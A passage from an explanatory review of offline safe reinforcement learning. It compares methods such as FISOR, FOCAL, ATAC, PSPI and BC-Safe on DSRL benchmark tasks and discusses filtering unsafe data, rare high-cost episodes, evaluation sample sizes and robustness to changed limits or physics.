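| Hopper | 0.64 (0.72) | 0.73 (0.45) | 0.14 (0.55) | 0.83 (0.00) |
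| HalfCheetah | 0.97 (0.55) | 0.98 (0.31) | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.95 (0.00) |
| Walker2d | 0.75 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.76) | 0.57 (0.97) | 0.72 (0.42) |
| Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.61 (3.65) | 0.49 (1.29) | 0.33 (0.39) | 0.47 (0.39) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.63 (2.09) | 0.43 (0.32) | 0.39 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.17) |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.25 (1.45) | 0.59 (1.22) | 0.36 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.70) |

All four methods keep the three walking robots within the limit, so these tasks no longer show which methods are safer. Of the methods compared, only FISOR and FOCAL stay within the limit on all 26 tasks. The 26 tasks don't include Safety-Gymnasium's circle tasks, which were among the hardest in 2023.

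"Within the limit" here describes an average over three training runs of 20 episodes each. On one car task, FOCAL's normalised cost is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two must have had costs near zero. A user who trained FOCAL only once could have ended up with the unsafe policy.

Using simulator tests to choose which checkpoint to report also affects safety scores. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that LSPC's developers evaluated their policy every 20,000 steps over a million steps of training and published the best of the 50 results. The standard DSRL procedure scores the final policy instead.

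*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a familiar algorithm, TD3+BC, as the learner inside a constrained method and tests it on the Bullet tasks.

### Deleting the unsafe steps

Li and colleagues, whose wrong-reward experiments are described above, tried a much simpler approach. Their theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will stay in safe states if the data contain only safe states. They therefore deleted every step with a non-zero cost from 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, using the true reward. Neither algorithm was given any information about costs or limits.

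The table compares them with the best specialised method for each task in DSRL's 2023 results, excluding behaviour cloning. Costs are again in brackets. ATAC and PSPI don't take a cost limit as input, so their actual cost is the same whether the limit is 20, 40 or 80. Their normalised cost is the average of the actual cost divided by each limit, which equals 1 when the actual cost is 34.29.

| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised method |
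|---|---|---|---|
| Point, button 1 | 0.08 (0.82) | 0.10 (1.04) | 0.13 (1.35) |
| Point, button 2 | 0.14 (0.89) | 0.19 (1.29) | 0.15 (1.51) |
| Point, circle 1 | 0.40 (2.79) | 0.34 (2.39) | 0.59 (0.69) |
| Point, circle 2 | 0.61 (4.45) | 0.55 (2.84) | 0.64 (1.05) |
| Point, goal 1 | 0.58 (0.94) | 0.59 (0.90) | 0.71 (0.98) |
| Point, goal 2 | 0.55 (2.30) | 0.45 (2.55) | 0.40 (1.31) |
| Point, push 1 | 0.18 (0.51) | 0.20 (0.85) | 0.33 (0.86) |
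| Point, push 2 | 0.10 (0.68) | 0.10 (0.81) | 0.23 (0.99) |
| Car, button 1 | −0.06 (1.25) | −0.08 (1.11) | 0.21 (1.60) |
| Car, button 2 | −0.11 (1.22) | −0.08 (1.04) | 0.13 (1.58) |
| Car, circle 1 | 0.66 (5.51) | 0.64 (5.92) | 0.60 (1.73) |
| Car, circle 2 | 0.64 (5.96) | 0.64 (5.99) | 0.66 (2.53) |
| Car, goal 1 | 0.50 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.78) | 0.47 (0.78) |
| Car, goal 2 | 0.24 (1.00) | 0.24 (1.05) | 0.25 (0.91) |
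| Car, push 1 | 0.33 (0.96) | 0.32 (0.75) | 0.31 (0.40) |
| Car, push 2 | 0.10 (0.95) | 0.11 (0.81) | 0.09 (1.07) |

ATAC stays within the limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the specialised methods, even when the best specialised method is picked for each task. ATAC's rewards are often somewhat lower. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect that more careful filtering could improve them. They chose the pessimism settings by running policies in the simulator.

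The circle tasks are a clear failure. A normalised cost of 5.96 is an actual cost of about 204 in a 500-step episode. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, because the other methods struggle too. The filter may add to the problem. The reward encourages driving towards the edge of the safe zone, but the filter removes every step outside it. The data therefore contain no examples of driving back in, so one small mistake could lead to hundreds of violations.

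The filtering looks less impressive next to BC-Safe, which stayed within the limit on 13 of the same 16 tasks in the 2023 tests. On the first point-circle task, BC-Safe matched ATAC's reward with a cost of 0.16 instead of 2.79. It discards whole episodes that exceed the limit, so the episodes it keeps may still include a robot briefly crossing the boundary and returning. Pessimistic learning earned more reward on some tasks, such as 0.58 against BC-Safe's 0.43 on the first point-goal task.

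### Rare and unlabelled harm

A limit on average cost allows rare episodes with very high costs. Suppose that each violation adds 1 to an episode's cost, and that a policy has no violations in 95 per cent of its episodes and 400 in each of the rest. Its average cost is 20, so it meets a limit of 20, but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is 200, ten times the limit. Reporting that second average, or the share of episodes above the limit, would reveal the problem.

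The tests would also need enough episodes. A test of 20 episodes would miss all of this policy's failures 36 per cent of the time, and the policy would then look completely safe. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of episodes go badly wrong, a user needs about 300 episodes in a row without a serious failure.

Every method in this section, not only filtering, requires someone to label dangers in advance. MetaDrive assigns costs to collisions, leaving the road and speeding, but braking sharply enough to injure a passenger would have no cost unless someone added a rule for it. A count of violations also doesn't show how serious each one is, since ten light touches and ten violent crashes can have the same total.

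### When the limit or the environment changes

A user may want to tighten or loosen the cost limit after training. CDT can adapt because it takes the desired cost as an input, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues considered sequence models the only methods that adapted effectively. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also addresses limits that change at deployment. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its method on all 38 DSRL tasks with three limits each.

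Changing the limit is a fairly mild test, because DSRL's data already include behaviour at many levels of cost and the robot works as before. Changing the physics is a harder test. If the car's brakes weakened after training, FOCAL would still evaluate candidate actions using cost estimates learned with the old brakes, and might accept one that no longer stops the car in time. All the DSRL results above come from unchanged simulators, and Liu and colleagues list environmental changes among the factors that better metrics should cover.

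*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies safety under changes in physical properties that the agent can't observe. It proves that its added safety term doesn't change the ranking of policies that never violate the constraint. The proof concerns the training objective, so it doesn't establish how often a policy trained on old data would cause harm after such a change.

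*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting performance after such a change, along with how well the dataset covers the task and how often the policy takes actions outside the data. Two of its other measures suit a real machine: how often a safety filter overrides the policy, and how often the policy disagrees with the existing controller in "shadow mode", where the policy proposes actions but the existing controller stays in charge. Shadow mode can reveal unusual choices before they hurt anyone, though it can't show what would have happened if the machine had followed them.
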